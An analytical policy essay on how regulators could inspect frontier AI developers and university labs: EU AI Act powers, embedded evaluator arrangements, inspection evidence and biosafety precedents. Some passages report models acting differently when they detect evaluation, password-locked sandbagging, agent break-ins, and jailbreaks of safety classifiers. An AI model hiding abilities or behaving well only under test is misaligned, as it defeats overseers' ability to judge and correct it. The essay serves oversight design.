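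Companies might challenge any of these demands as a taking of property, for which the US Constitution requires compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide safety data that Monsanto had given to the Environmental Protection Agency, the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property. The government could owe compensation for disclosing data it had promised to keep secret, but not for using data that Monsanto had submitted knowing it might be disclosed.

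An agency can still read a company's research plans, but publishing them or passing them to competitors is risky, especially after promising confidentiality. An AI law would be slightly harder to defend than the pesticide law if it applied to research that needs no licence. Monsanto had submitted its data in exchange for permission to sell a product, whereas a developer that received a demand would get nothing in return. The government's best protection is a strict confidentiality rule in the statute itself.

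The First Amendment is a less obvious obstacle. It restricts the government's power to make people speak, and judges have applied it to corporate reports. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that required online businesses to report on how their products might harm children and give the reports to the attorney general on request. The judges objected that the state was forcing companies to express opinions on a controversial subject. A demand that a developer write about how dangerous its next model might be could meet the same objection. Courts are much less likely to object to a demand for the developer's existing schedule and test results, because they have long treated orders to produce documents as a normal part of investigations.

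*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that the First Amendment probably protects algorithms and academic research, gives commercial research perhaps less protection and does not protect model weights. The paper mainly examines laws that would require approval for a model's release or make research findings secret. Such laws stop people from publishing, which courts rarely permit. An official who reads a research plan in confidence does not stop anyone from publishing, so the strongest constitutional objection the paper examines does not apply.

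### A request for a work programme

There are no reports so far of the AI Office asking a developer for its full research plan. Suppose the company in the earlier examples already sells a model with systemic risk in the EU and is planning a successor that will take 4.8 × 10^25 operations to train. Officials have no particular suspicion, but they want to know what the company is planning.

Their letter would cite Article 91(1) as its legal basis. It would give its purpose as checking whether the company is meeting its duties to notify the Commission of new models and to manage systemic risk. It might allow 20 working days for a reply, and would mention the fines. The officials could then ask for the following:

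| Item | Risk it could reveal | Support in Article 91 |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs planned for the next 12 months, with compute and start dates | A large run without the required notice | Strong for models intended for the EU market |
| Aim of each project and the abilities the company expects | Work that is hazardous by design, such as training a model to attack networks | Fair for models intended for the market, weak for pure research |
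| Schedule of safety tests, and who can stop a run after a bad result | No time for tests, or nobody with authority to act on them | Fairly strong for models intended for the market |
| Isolation of test environments, and the permissions of models inside them | A model that could escape during a test | Disputed for unreleased models |
| Protection of weights and computing sites | Theft by outsiders or staff | Strong for models on sale, disputed for unfinished ones |
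| Planned internal uses, with permissions and human review | Models that change code or launch training runs unsupervised | Disputed |
| Staff and compute assigned to safety work | Safety promises that nobody has time to keep | Fair, and stronger if the company signed the Code of Practice |
| Dated versions of the plan, with reasons for changes | Managers cutting tests to meet a deadline | Strong for a specific test, weak for a whole archive |
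| Small experiments on new training methods | A cheap route to dangerous abilities | Weak |

The Commission's best argument for demanding most of these items is Article 55, which requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from the "development" of their models as well as from their sale and use. Officials can hardly check this without seeing how the company develops models. The company can reply that the duty concerns the model it already sells, and that its successor is a different model, covered by the research exemption until release. The Commission has a stronger answer for the list of training runs, because the duty to notify can begin before a model is finished.

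The legal support is weakest for some of the most dangerous work. If the company's researchers train a model to design pathogens, solely to study the danger, the exemption for scientific research probably covers the project. The company could then legally leave it out of its answer. Officials should therefore ask whether the company has omitted any projects and on what legal ground. The company might refuse to say even that, but a false answer could lead to a fine.

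The Code of Practice gives officials another way to seek information about the work programme. A company that signed it must have a safety framework that includes estimates of when it will develop a model in a higher risk tier than any it already has. It must also decide at which points during development it will run tests. Officials can ask for the internal forecasts and schedules behind these statements, which are a large part of a work programme, and say they need them to check the framework. Companies that did not sign avoid these commitments, but Christoph notes that the Commission warns them in its guidelines to expect more requests for information, and more detailed ones.

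A company might object that the whole letter is a fishing expedition. The Commission lost a case of this kind in 2016, when the Court of Justice annulled its demand for information from the cement producer HeidelbergCement. The Commission had asked a very large number of questions on many subjects but explained its suspicions only vaguely, even after years of investigation. Article 91 gives officials more freedom because they may check compliance without suspecting an infringement. They must still show that the information is necessary, so the letter should state which duty each item helps them check.

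Officials could send the request in two stages. They would first ask for the list of planned runs, the test schedule and the security arrangements, which might fill 30 pages, most of which the company already has. They would then ask for drafts, staffing figures and records of decisions only for the one or two projects that worried them. Demanding every draft at the start would take up more of the engineers' and officials' time and make the request harder to defend in court.

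The most serious practical objection is that companies would start writing plans with the regulator in mind. Managers could keep a tidy official version for Brussels and make the real decisions in conversation. Engineers who knew that officials might read their notes could stop recording their doubts, which would make the company less safe. Keeping the documents confidential would help with leaks, but it wouldn't make engineers more candid, because they would be worried about the regulator reading their notes.

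Officials can make a false plan harder to maintain by asking for records that the company needs to function. A company can describe a training run however it likes, but it must reserve the right number of chips for the right dates and give its engineers a schedule they can follow. If the plan it gives officials shows four weeks of safety tests, but its chip reservations leave four days between the end of training and internal use, officials can ask it to explain the difference. The version history of a shared document also shows when someone changed the document, unless the company has deleted that history.

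Deleting records is also risky. Orrick cites a competition case about industrial bags in which the Commission raised a company's fine by 10% because an employee had destroyed a document, even though the company later produced a copy.

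## Inspecting sites, questioning staff and testing models

A company writes its own documents, so even honest ones reflect its managers' choices about what to measure and how to describe it. In August 2026 Anthropic reported publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, was allowed to read the private version of the report. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic put its central estimate only just below two in that version and conceded that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the company's mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already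 crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

The public sentence contained nothing false, but a regulator that had read only that version would have concluded that the company had not crossed a line that it may have crossed. To judge such cases better, officials need to inspect the premises or logs, question the staff or test the model themselves.

### Premises, staff and logs

A site visit reveals less at an AI company than at a chemical works, because walking round a data centre does not show what a model can do. But it lets officials check physical claims, such as whether guards control access to the room where the weights are stored, or whether the engineer who is supposed to be able to stop a training run is on duty and knows how. Officials can also use the company's computers to look at records it would not have thought to send, and secure them before anyone edits them.

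Interviews are most useful for finding out where to look. If an engineer mentions that the testers used an old version of a model, officials can ask for the log of that test. Officials will learn more if they choose whom to question, rather than leaving the choice to the company, and if no manager or company lawyer is in the room.

Logs record what a model did, when, and with which permissions. Anthropic found its three break-ins of summer 2026 by reviewing about 141,000 test runs, and a list of the models' abilities would not have revealed them. But logs exist only if the company keeps them. Officials also cannot read 141,000 transcripts themselves, so they will need software, probably including AI, to search them.

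Testing a company's systems can reveal more than reading about them. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein, a METR researcher, spent three weeks attacking part of the monitoring and security that Anthropic applies to its internal AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. A written description of the monitoring would probably not have listed them, because the company did not know about them.

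### What each level of model access can establish

With ordinary queries, a tester can show that a product is able to do something. If it writes a working attack on a well-defended network, the question is settled. A failure proves much less, because a filter may have blocked the answer or the tester may have asked badly. Even many clean results leave room for danger. If a tester sends N independent queries and gets no dangerous answer, the highest rate p of dangerous answers that is still compatible with this result, at 95% confidence, is given by

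(1 − p)^N = 0.05, or roughly p ≈ 3/N.

After 1,000 clean queries, p could still be 0.3%. A product that handles a million similar requests a day could then give 3,000 dangerous answers daily. The formula also assumes that the test queries resemble real ones, which is a poor assumption if the real ones come from attackers.

Internal versions let a tester study a model apart from its safeguards. A "helpful-only" version shows what the model could do for a thief or for the company's own staff. Checkpoints, which are versions saved during training, show when an ability appeared, and officials can compare that date with when the company says it discovered the ability. A tester may also get to read the model's raw chain of thought, the working text it produces before it answers, which sometimes shows why it did something. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic,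 Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought.

A tester who has a model's weights can run it without the company watching or changing anything. The tester can also train the model a little further to check whether it has been performing below its ability, and can measure the activity inside the network. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue that audits without this kind of access miss problems that methods that use it would find. The weights do not show how the company trained the model or what permissions the model has when in use.

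Source code can provide some of the missing information. A tester can learn from the training code what behaviour the company rewarded. The code around an internal agent can show which databases the agent can open and whether a human has to approve its changes. But the code reveals little about the model's abilities, because those are in the weights. Two models built with identical code can differ greatly if one was trained for longer or on different data.

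### Article 92, read closely

According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the AI Office can evaluate general-purpose models on either of two grounds. One is to check whether the provider is complying with the AI Act, but only where the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. Officials must therefore seek documents first, and a provider could delay an evaluation by promising that the next batch will contain everything officials need.

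The other ground for evaluating a model is to investigate systemic risks at EU level, "in particular" after a qualified alert from the scientific panel. This ground covers only models with systemic risk, but the Office does not have to show that documents provided too little information, and "in particular" implies that it can act without an alert. For a frontier model, this is the more useful ground. On either ground, the Office must consult the European AI Board before it evaluates the model.

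The Commission may appoint experts to do the testing, including members of the scientific panel, but they must be independent of AI providers. This helps an office with few testers of its own, but it also exposes providers' secrets to more people.

Access can be through an API, which lets other software send queries to a model, or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The article does not mention weights. A provider could argue that legislators would have named the weights, the company's most valuable file, if they had wanted officials to have them. The Office could answer that the weights are an appropriate means because some risks cannot be investigated in any other way. The two sides might agree to let testers retrain and study the model on the provider's own machines, so that the weights never leave.

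Which versions of a model the article covers is also debatable. The Commission counts everything built from one large training run as the same model, so the helpful-only version of a model already on sale should be part of the "model concerned", and the Office can ask to test it. If a provider has never released a model, it would invoke the research exemption, as it would against a request for documents.

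Article 92 gives the Office no right to enter premises or question staff. Before asking for access, the Office may hold a structured dialogue about internal tests and safeguards, but the provider chooses who attends. A provider that refuses access risks a fine.

### Can officials inspect a model provider on site?

The AI Office can inspect a company on site as the maker of a product, but not simply as the maker of a model. Its on-site powers are in Article 75a of the AI Act, which the 2026 amendments added and ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 75a AI Act Supervisory and enforcement powers of the AI Office* reproduces. The article applies only to AI systems that the Office alone supervises: those whose provider also made the underlying model and, as Christoph notes, those that are part of very large online platforms. OpenAI makes both ChatGPT and the model inside it, so officials could visit OpenAI about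 ChatGPT. They could not use Article 75a to visit a company that only licenses its model to others.

During an inspection, officials may enter business premises in the EU, examine and copy data in any medium, seal rooms and records, and ask staff for explanations and record the answers. They can also inspect remotely. If the company obstructs them, national authorities must help, with the police if necessary. The Office may order a company to give access to its AI systems and explain them, and to preserve documents. It can inspect before opening a formal investigation.

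If national law requires a judge's permission, the judge checks that the use of force would be neither arbitrary nor excessive. The judge may ask why the Office suspects an infringement and how serious the suspected infringement is, but may not demand the Office's file or decide whether the inspection is necessary. Only the Court of Justice can review whether the Office's decision is lawful.

The drafters took most of this from older EU laws. Under Regulation 1/2003, which governs competition cases, Commission officials have the same rights to enter, copy, seal and question. They can also search the homes of directors and staff if a court agrees, whereas Article 75a mentions only business premises. In one competition case, the Commission fined the energy company E.ON €38 million because someone broke a seal overnight. The Digital Services Act lets inspectors demand explanations of a platform's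 algorithms on the spot and enter the premises of some other firms that may hold relevant information. Article 75a covers the premises "of the operator concerned", so it is doubtful whether officials could enter a cloud provider's data centre where the company only rents chips.

Competition law suggests that the AI Office could not lawfully use a visit about a company's chatbot to look for evidence about its next model. In *Deutsche Bahn* (2015), the Court of Justice annulled two inspection decisions because the Commission had told its officials about a separate suspicion before an earlier visit on another subject, and they had come back with documents about it. Officials may open a new inquiry into something they come across by chance, but they may not be briefed beforehand to look for it.

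Article 75a could still bring officials close to research. If Pistillo is right that a developer puts a coding agent into service by giving it to its own engineers, the Office could inspect the European offices where those engineers use the agent and read the agent's logs. But some developers may have no such offices, and the most important computers are often in the United States.

### Access by agreement

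So far, most of what outsiders know about unreleased models comes from access the companies chose to give them. Anthropic and OpenAI have given the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation models to test before release, as well as non-public versions of classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. Charnock and colleagues report that the government testers found ways round these filters, including universal jailbreaks, which work on almost any request, and that the companies used the findings to strengthen the filters. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI states that outside assessors received early checkpoints of its o3 model as well as the version it was about to launch, and dates the practice to GPT-4.

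The institutes can publish, and in late 2024 they issued joint reports on their tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. OpenAI includes outside findings in its own documents "where possible and relevant", so it decides which ones to report. The newer American arrangements are harder to judge because the federal framework is unpublished and only a select group of companies knows its details, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026).

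An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who works inside a company with access close to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR would have such access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff moved into the company's offices and use its equipment and internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) notes that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish but can require redactions.

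Redactions can remove much of the evidence from a published report. METR began an eleven-week study at Anthropic in August, with about fifteen staff interviews and internal data on compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It concluded that the company was improving its models at around twice the earlier rate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say what kind of evidence was missing.

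A committee of the British House of Commons then asked about the missing evidence. On 4 December Anthropic refused to hand it over. In the company's letter to the committee, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) accepts that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify. The AI Office might have more success. Anthropic must have seen the unredacted text to redact it, so the Office could ask for it under Article 91, at least where it bears on models sold in Europe.

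OpenAI's scheme is narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and can set its own priorities within that run. Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to undermine their developers' controls and whether anyone would notice (Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026)). Goodfire studies the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

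Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in unusual detail. For six weeks, Transluce's staff may use a few models, including at least one available only inside OpenAI, and read their chains of thought. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any request for more access. Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models, although outsiders have no other way to learn about them. Its full report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

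Under terms Apollo accepted, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), it cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it in interviews unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. The restriction protects OpenAI from the publication of unverified claims, but it also gives the company a say over whether the testimony most likely to embarrass it is published.

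In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee level" access. MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive, and Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. By early December, Apollo was saying that OpenAI had narrowed its pilot, which might leave Apollo unable to reach a definite finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

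Under the White House accord of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December "to monitor model safety", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The pledges are voluntary, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. None of the five commitments Stan lists covers what an auditor may see or publish.

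| Arrangement | Who publishes | Who can redact | Who controls access |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK and US testing institutes | The institutes; companies also summarise results | Terms not public | The company, model by model |
| METR at Anthropic | METR | Anthropic; METR may disclose that it did | Anthropic |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Apollo, in two reports | OpenAI, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI |
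| Transluce at OpenAI | Transluce, on released models only | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| METR and Goodfire at OpenAI | The assessors | OpenAI, which can also ask for delays | OpenAI |
| Accord auditors | Not settled | Not settled | The company that hires them |

The last column shows the main weakness. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answers no, partly because METR has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. The paper is right about authority but understates the value of the information METR provides. METR has twice published conclusions less reassuring than Anthropic's own, once in the August disagreement over the threshold and once in an earlier review, where METR (2026) judged that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. A company that wants credit for openness loses some of it by throwing its assessors out, but it may accept that loss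 if they find something that could stop a product worth billions.

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that no standards exist yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. A legislature could set some without requiring officials to visit the site. For example, it could require a developer to give the regulator every evaluator's report unredacted, and to explain within days why it had cut off an evaluator's access.

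### Resident inspectors in nuclear plants and banks

In the September essay that promised the embedded evaluators, Dario Amodei compared them with the supervisors who work inside banks. Both have daily contact with the company they examine. But American bank examiners can question a bank's officers under oath, and the bank cannot make them leave. Their findings belong to the agency, so the bank needs permission to disclose them. At Anthropic and OpenAI, the assessor needs the company's permission to disclose findings.

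The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission normally stations at least two inspectors at each nuclear power plant. The operator must give them an office and the same immediate access that regular employees have. Staff may not warn one another that an inspector has arrived. The Commission moves its inspectors to another plant after some years so that they don't grow too close to the people they watch.

Even so, resident inspectors can miss serious problems. In March 2002, workers repairing the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football into the reactor's steel lid, leaving about a centimetre of lining to hold back the pressure. The corrosion had gone on for years with inspectors on site, and the Commission's own review found that they had known of warning signs but had not followed them up. An official inside an AI company would have a harder job,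 because there is no settled list of warning signs for AI.

### Do inspections work?

The best evidence comes from fields where officials chose which firms to inspect at random, so that the inspected and uninspected firms were otherwise alike. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012), Levine, Toffel and Johnson compared 409 workplaces in hazardous industries that California's workplace safety agency had randomly selected for inspection with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not selected. Relative to the uninspected workplaces, injuries at the inspected ones fell by 9.4% and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. They found no sign that inspections reduced employment or sales, or drove firms out of business.

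For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the environmental regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat on an experiment with 960 industrial plants. The regulator roughly doubled inspections at a randomly chosen half of the plants, and it had to assign the extra visits at random. Compliance at those plants rose only slightly. The extra visits found few extreme polluters, which the regulator was already inspecting often on its own judgment. Some plants could expect ten inspections a year, while half got fewer than one. The researchers estimate from a model that an inspection the regulator targets itself cuts pollution about three times as much as a random one, and that the regulator would do better still if it knew more about which plants were polluting.

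The Californian inspectors were looking for known hazards, such as machines without guards, which an employer can fix in a week. AI companies have similar hazards, such as a test environment left connected to the internet or a password shared by too many people, and inspections would probably reduce these. The study gives much less reason to think that inspectors would spot a dangerous new ability in an AI model. Researchers also couldn't measure the effect of AI inspections in the same way, because there are only a handful of frontier developers and, so far, no disasters to count.

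The Gujarat result is relevant to AI regulators, even though they would have far fewer sites to inspect than the hundreds of factories there. A regulator could visit every frontier developer, but it would have to choose among hundreds of projects inside each one, and it would face the same problem of not knowing where to look. Notices, tips and document requests make a visit worthwhile by helping the regulator choose. A few random checks would still be useful, because they can uncover problems the regulator did not suspect.

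### Warrants under the Fourth Amendment

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches of businesses as well as homes. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the Supreme Court let police search a Brooklyn junkyard without a warrant because the trade was "closely regulated". Such inspections are allowed only if the government has a substantial interest, the inspections are necessary, and the statute limits them well enough to substitute for a warrant.

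Lawmakers should not count on this exception for closely regulated industries to cover AI. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the US Supreme Court struck down a rule that made hotels show their guest registers to the police on demand. The Court said it had recognised only four such industries (liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and junkyards), and it refused to add hotels, although cities have regulated them for centuries. A frontier AI developer could argue that its industry has a weaker claim to the label than hotels, because the first state laws on its work are barely a year old.

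*Patel* requires that a business be able to take its objections to a neutral decision-maker before it is penalized for refusing an inspection. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Court required a warrant for workplace safety inspections when the employer does not consent, but judges could issue one without evidence of a particular violation if the agency had chosen the site under a neutral plan. An AI statute could fairly easily do the same, with a judge on call and a published rule such as two visits a year to every developer above a compute threshold. A developer could use the resulting delay of a day or two to hide or fix problems, so the statute should also let officials get a warrant without telling the company.

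### Stolen weights, staged visits and models that notice the test

Companies fear that inspectors will leak a model's weights or have them stolen. A regulator that kept copies from every developer would be an attractive target for thieves, so it should not keep any. A model with 4 × 10^11 parameters, stored at two bytes each, fills 800 gigabytes. Testers working on the company's machines, over a connection limited to 10 megabits a second, would need more than seven days of continuous transfer to copy it out, and the company's alarms should go off well before then. OpenAI already does something similar by supplying the devices that Transluce uses on site. Officials will still learn how the company protects itself, which would also be useful to a thief, so the state should vet them as carefully as it vets people who handle military secrets. Leaving the vetting to the company, as in Transluce's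 pilot, would let the company choose its inspectors.

Staged visits are a harder problem, because an engineer can change an agent's permissions in seconds and change them back when the visitors have gone. A factory could not hide a leaking pipe that quickly. Unannounced visits help, and so does the nuclear rule against warning colleagues. Officials can also check that they are testing the right model by computing a hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file. If the hash of the weights under test matches the one in last month's deployment log, the company has not swapped the model, provided that officials ran the calculation themselves and have some reason to trust the log. Changes to permissions normally leave a record too, so a burst of changes on the morning of the visit would be worth asking about.

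A model might also behave well only because it recognises a test. Apollo Research's earlier work with OpenAI showed that models behave differently when they are aware of being evaluated. Similarly, Volkswagen programmed its diesel engines to recognise the official emissions test and run cleanly during it. Researchers at West Virginia University discovered the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on the road, where one car model emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. The equivalent for AI is to read the logs of a model's ordinary internal work, when it has no particular reason to think it is being tested. Apollo plans to do this at OpenAI as one of its four lines of inquiry.

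Access to a model's weights gives testers another way to uncover abilities it hides. For *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained language models to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password. A little further training without the password, on a few good examples of the task, was often enough to restore the hidden ability. Those models were not trying to resist the extra training, but a more capable model that understood its purpose might be able to. Testers could detect this by reading the model's chain of thought, if it reasons there about what it is doing. A tester who has only the public chatbot can neither retrain the model nor read its chain of thought, and can report only how it behaves when someone may be watching.

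## Access to university research records

Most of the powers described so far apply to companies, and few would cover a university group that never puts a model on the market. But universities keep many records that describe planned research, and regulators in biology and export control have long used such records.

### How university research differs

A university group usually has far less compute than a company. With eight chips of the kind assumed earlier, it would need about 99 years to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. The exception is a group with access to a public supercomputer. JUPITER, at Jülich in Germany, has about 24,000 AI chips, so a project using the whole machine would pass the threshold in about 12 days. But many projects usually share such machines, and a committee decides how much computing time each one gets.

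Computer scientists at universities publish early, often posting a paper and its code online as soon as they finish. A regulator can therefore read about most academic work within months without needing any legal power. Unpublished files cover the period before a paper appears and things that papers leave out, such as failed experiments and accidents.

There are only a few frontier developers but thousands of academic groups, many of which consist of a professor and a few doctoral students who leave after several years. No regulator could visit them all. But much of their work is publicly funded, so a funding body has read a description of it in advance. Under American grant rules, federal agencies and their inspectors have the right to see any records relevant to an award. An AI regulator that is not the funder has no such right, unless the law requires the funder to share the records.

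The danger in academic AI research often comes from what others do with an idea. Researchers in Munich and Heidelberg developed latent diffusion, a way of generating images that needs much less computing power. The company Stability AI supplied the chips for a larger version, Stable Diffusion, which came out in August 2022, and people were soon using it to make fake sexual images. An official reading the group's early plans would have found a sensible project on efficiency.

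AI agents create a more direct risk. The models that broke into other organisations' computers in summer 2026 belonged to large companies, but a university group can download a capable model and connect it to the internet without training a large one itself.

### What the files contain

Universities and their funders hold at least six kinds of record that could help a regulator:

| Record | What it could tell a regulator | What it would miss |
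|---|---|---|
| Grant application | Aims, methods, staff and budget, often a year ahead | Later changes of direction, and work paid for from other money |
| Ethics-review file | Use of volunteers or personal data | Danger to people who are not taking part in the study |
| Computing allocation | Number of chips, hours and dates | The purpose, beyond a title and summary, and chips rented elsewhere |
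| Data agreement | Access to sensitive material, such as unpublished virus sequences | Work with public data |
| Doctoral plan | Early ideas, and who supervises them | Anything the student thought of after the first year |
| Industry contract | The sponsor, access to its models, ownership of results, limits on publication | Informal cooperation and professors' private consulting |

Ethics files are of limited use to AI regulators. American review boards exist to protect the people who take part in a study, and under federal rules they should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained. A project that trains an agent to attack computer networks has no human subjects, so it may never come before a board.

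Computing allocations are harder to falsify because the cluster also logs what each project used. A regulator could compare the two and ask about a project that requested 500 chip-hours and used 50,000. It could also use industry contracts to identify academic work that is really part of a company's development programme.

These records would not normally show whether an agent can reach the internet, which other computers it can use, or who can stop it. Officials would need a document written for that purpose, of the kind biologists already write.

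### How British laboratories notify the authorities

*The Genetically Modified Organisms (Contained Use) Regulations 2014* cover work with genetically modified organisms that universities and companies in Britain do behind barriers such as laboratory walls. They divide work with micro-organisms into four classes, from negligible risk (class 1) to high risk (class 4).

Before work begins, someone responsible for it must assess the risks and get expert advice on the assessment. For work in class 2 or above, the advice must come from a genetic modification safety committee. The laboratory keeps the assessment for at least ten years after the work stops and shows it to the authorities on request.

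The laboratory must also notify the authorities of its premises before first using them and wait for an acknowledgement, which the Health and Safety Executive must send within 10 working days. Class 1 work with micro-organisms requires nothing more. The authorities know where the laboratory is and can ask for its risk assessments, but they receive no notice of individual projects.

Each class 2 project needs its own notification. If the premises are new to such work, the laboratory may start 45 days after the acknowledgement unless the authorities object. If the premises have already been notified for class 2, or have consent for class 3 or 4, the laboratory can start as soon as the acknowledgement arrives.

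Class 3 and 4 projects need written consent. The authorities have 90 days after the acknowledgement to decide on a first project at a site, and 45 days for later ones if the laboratory has kept to its existing conditions. A first project could wait about 104 days, including the time for the acknowledgement. Anyone may send comments during the first 30 days. If the risk assessment shows that an emergency plan is needed, the authorities cannot consent until there is one.

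Two further rules would suit AI. A laboratory can file a single notification for a "connected programme of work" instead of one for every experiment. It must also immediately report any change or new information that may significantly affect the risks. Under similar rules, an AI group could declare a year's work on autonomous agents once, and notify the regulator again if an agent gained an unexpected ability.

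The scheme works because biologists largely agree on which organisms belong in which class, but AI researchers have no comparable list. A regulator could still copy the scheme's lowest level, where the laboratory writes and keeps its own risk assessment, because no official has to rank the danger in advance.

Good records do not guarantee that a building is safe. In 2007 foot-and-mouth virus escaped from a research and vaccine site at Pirbright, in the south of England, even though the government had licensed the site under separate rules on animal diseases and officials had a file on it. Investigators concluded that the virus had probably leaked from old drains in poor repair.

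### American biosafety committees and pathogen policy

In the United States, much of this oversight depends on government funding. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research, publishes guidelines for research with recombinant and synthetic genetic material. An institution that accepts NIH money for such research must follow them in all its work of this kind, including projects that a company or charity pays for.

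The institution sets up a biosafety committee with at least five members, two of whom must have no other connection to the institution. A few of the riskiest experiments need approval from both NIH and the committee. Many others need the committee's approval before they start. Lower-risk work only has to be registered with the committee when it begins, and some is exempt. The university therefore keeps most of the files, and NIH can ask for them. Since June 2025, institutions have had to publish the minutes of their committee meetings.

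Compliance has been patchy. In 2004 the Sunshine Project, a campaign group, asked hundreds of committees for their minutes and found that many rarely met or would not supply any. In 2006 a researcher at Texas A&M University became infected with *Brucella*, a bacterium that the government regulates as a potential weapon. Federal law required the university to report the infection, but it did so only the following year, after the Sunshine Project had used its right to see the university's records. The government suspended the university's work on such agents, and the university paid a $1 million fine.

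American policy on the most dangerous pathogens has been less stable. A policy published in May 2024 would have required universities to identify federally funded experiments that might make a pathogen more dangerous, and to submit plans for reducing the risk. It also recommended, but did not require, oversight of computer models that could help design such pathogens. On 5 May 2025, the day before the policy was due to take effect, President Trump ordered its revision or replacement within 120 days and suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. The White House missed the deadline, so universities had to apply the suspension while officials were still working out exactly which research it covered.

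The order calls for a reporting system that would cover privately funded work at institutions that receive federal money, as far as the law permits. An AI law could also use conditions on public funding to reach academic projects that a company sponsors, but these would have no effect on an institute that takes no public money.

Vague definitions can also weaken oversight of research. The US government's earlier policy on enhanced pathogens covered research "reasonably anticipated" to create one. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that nobody had defined the phrase, so a funder might not refer risky projects for review. A rule about AI projects that are reasonably expected to become dangerous would have the same defect.

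### Export controls and the exception for basic research

Universities in Europe and America already screen some research for danger because of export controls, which restrict the transfer of goods and knowledge with military uses. An email or a conversation with a foreign colleague can count as an export.

Basic research is largely free of these controls. The European Commission's *Commission Recommendation (EU) 2021/1700* (2021) suggests two ways to judge whether research is basic. The first is its technology readiness level, on a scale from 1 (basic principles) to 9 (a system proven in use). Results at levels 1 and 2 are generally basic science, levels 3 and 4 need individual judgment, and anything higher is not basic. The second is industry funding, which can indicate that research is not basic, especially when the sponsor may review papers before publication or keep the results to itself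 for a time.

These tests would work fairly well for AI. A proof about how networks learn would be at the bottom of the scale, and a working agent on a university cluster would be at level 4 or above. However, the recommendation isn't binding, and the scale measures how close a technology is to use, which is only loosely related to how dangerous it is.

The American exception for "fundamental research" is wider in one respect, because it covers technology that arises from research if the researchers intend to publish it. They lose the exception if they let a sponsor block publication. Under the European guidance, controlled technology counts as public only once it is available without restrictions. A European university may therefore need a licence to publish a controlled result that an American one could publish freely.

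The virologist Ron Fouchier had made a bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets. In 2012 the Dutch government required him to get an export licence before sending his paper to a journal. He applied under protest and received one. A Dutch court later agreed that he had needed the licence, but an appeal court set that ruling aside on procedural grounds, without deciding what counts as basic science.

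*The EU Research Security Initiative* (Héau, 2025) finds that European universities' awareness of export controls is still very uneven and that many lack the staff and money to apply them. AI researchers have little awareness of security risks in general, and Héau expects them to know even less about export rules. Licence decisions can take from several days to several months. American auditors who examined nine universities in 2020 found weaknesses in risk assessment, training, internal audits and compliance manuals.

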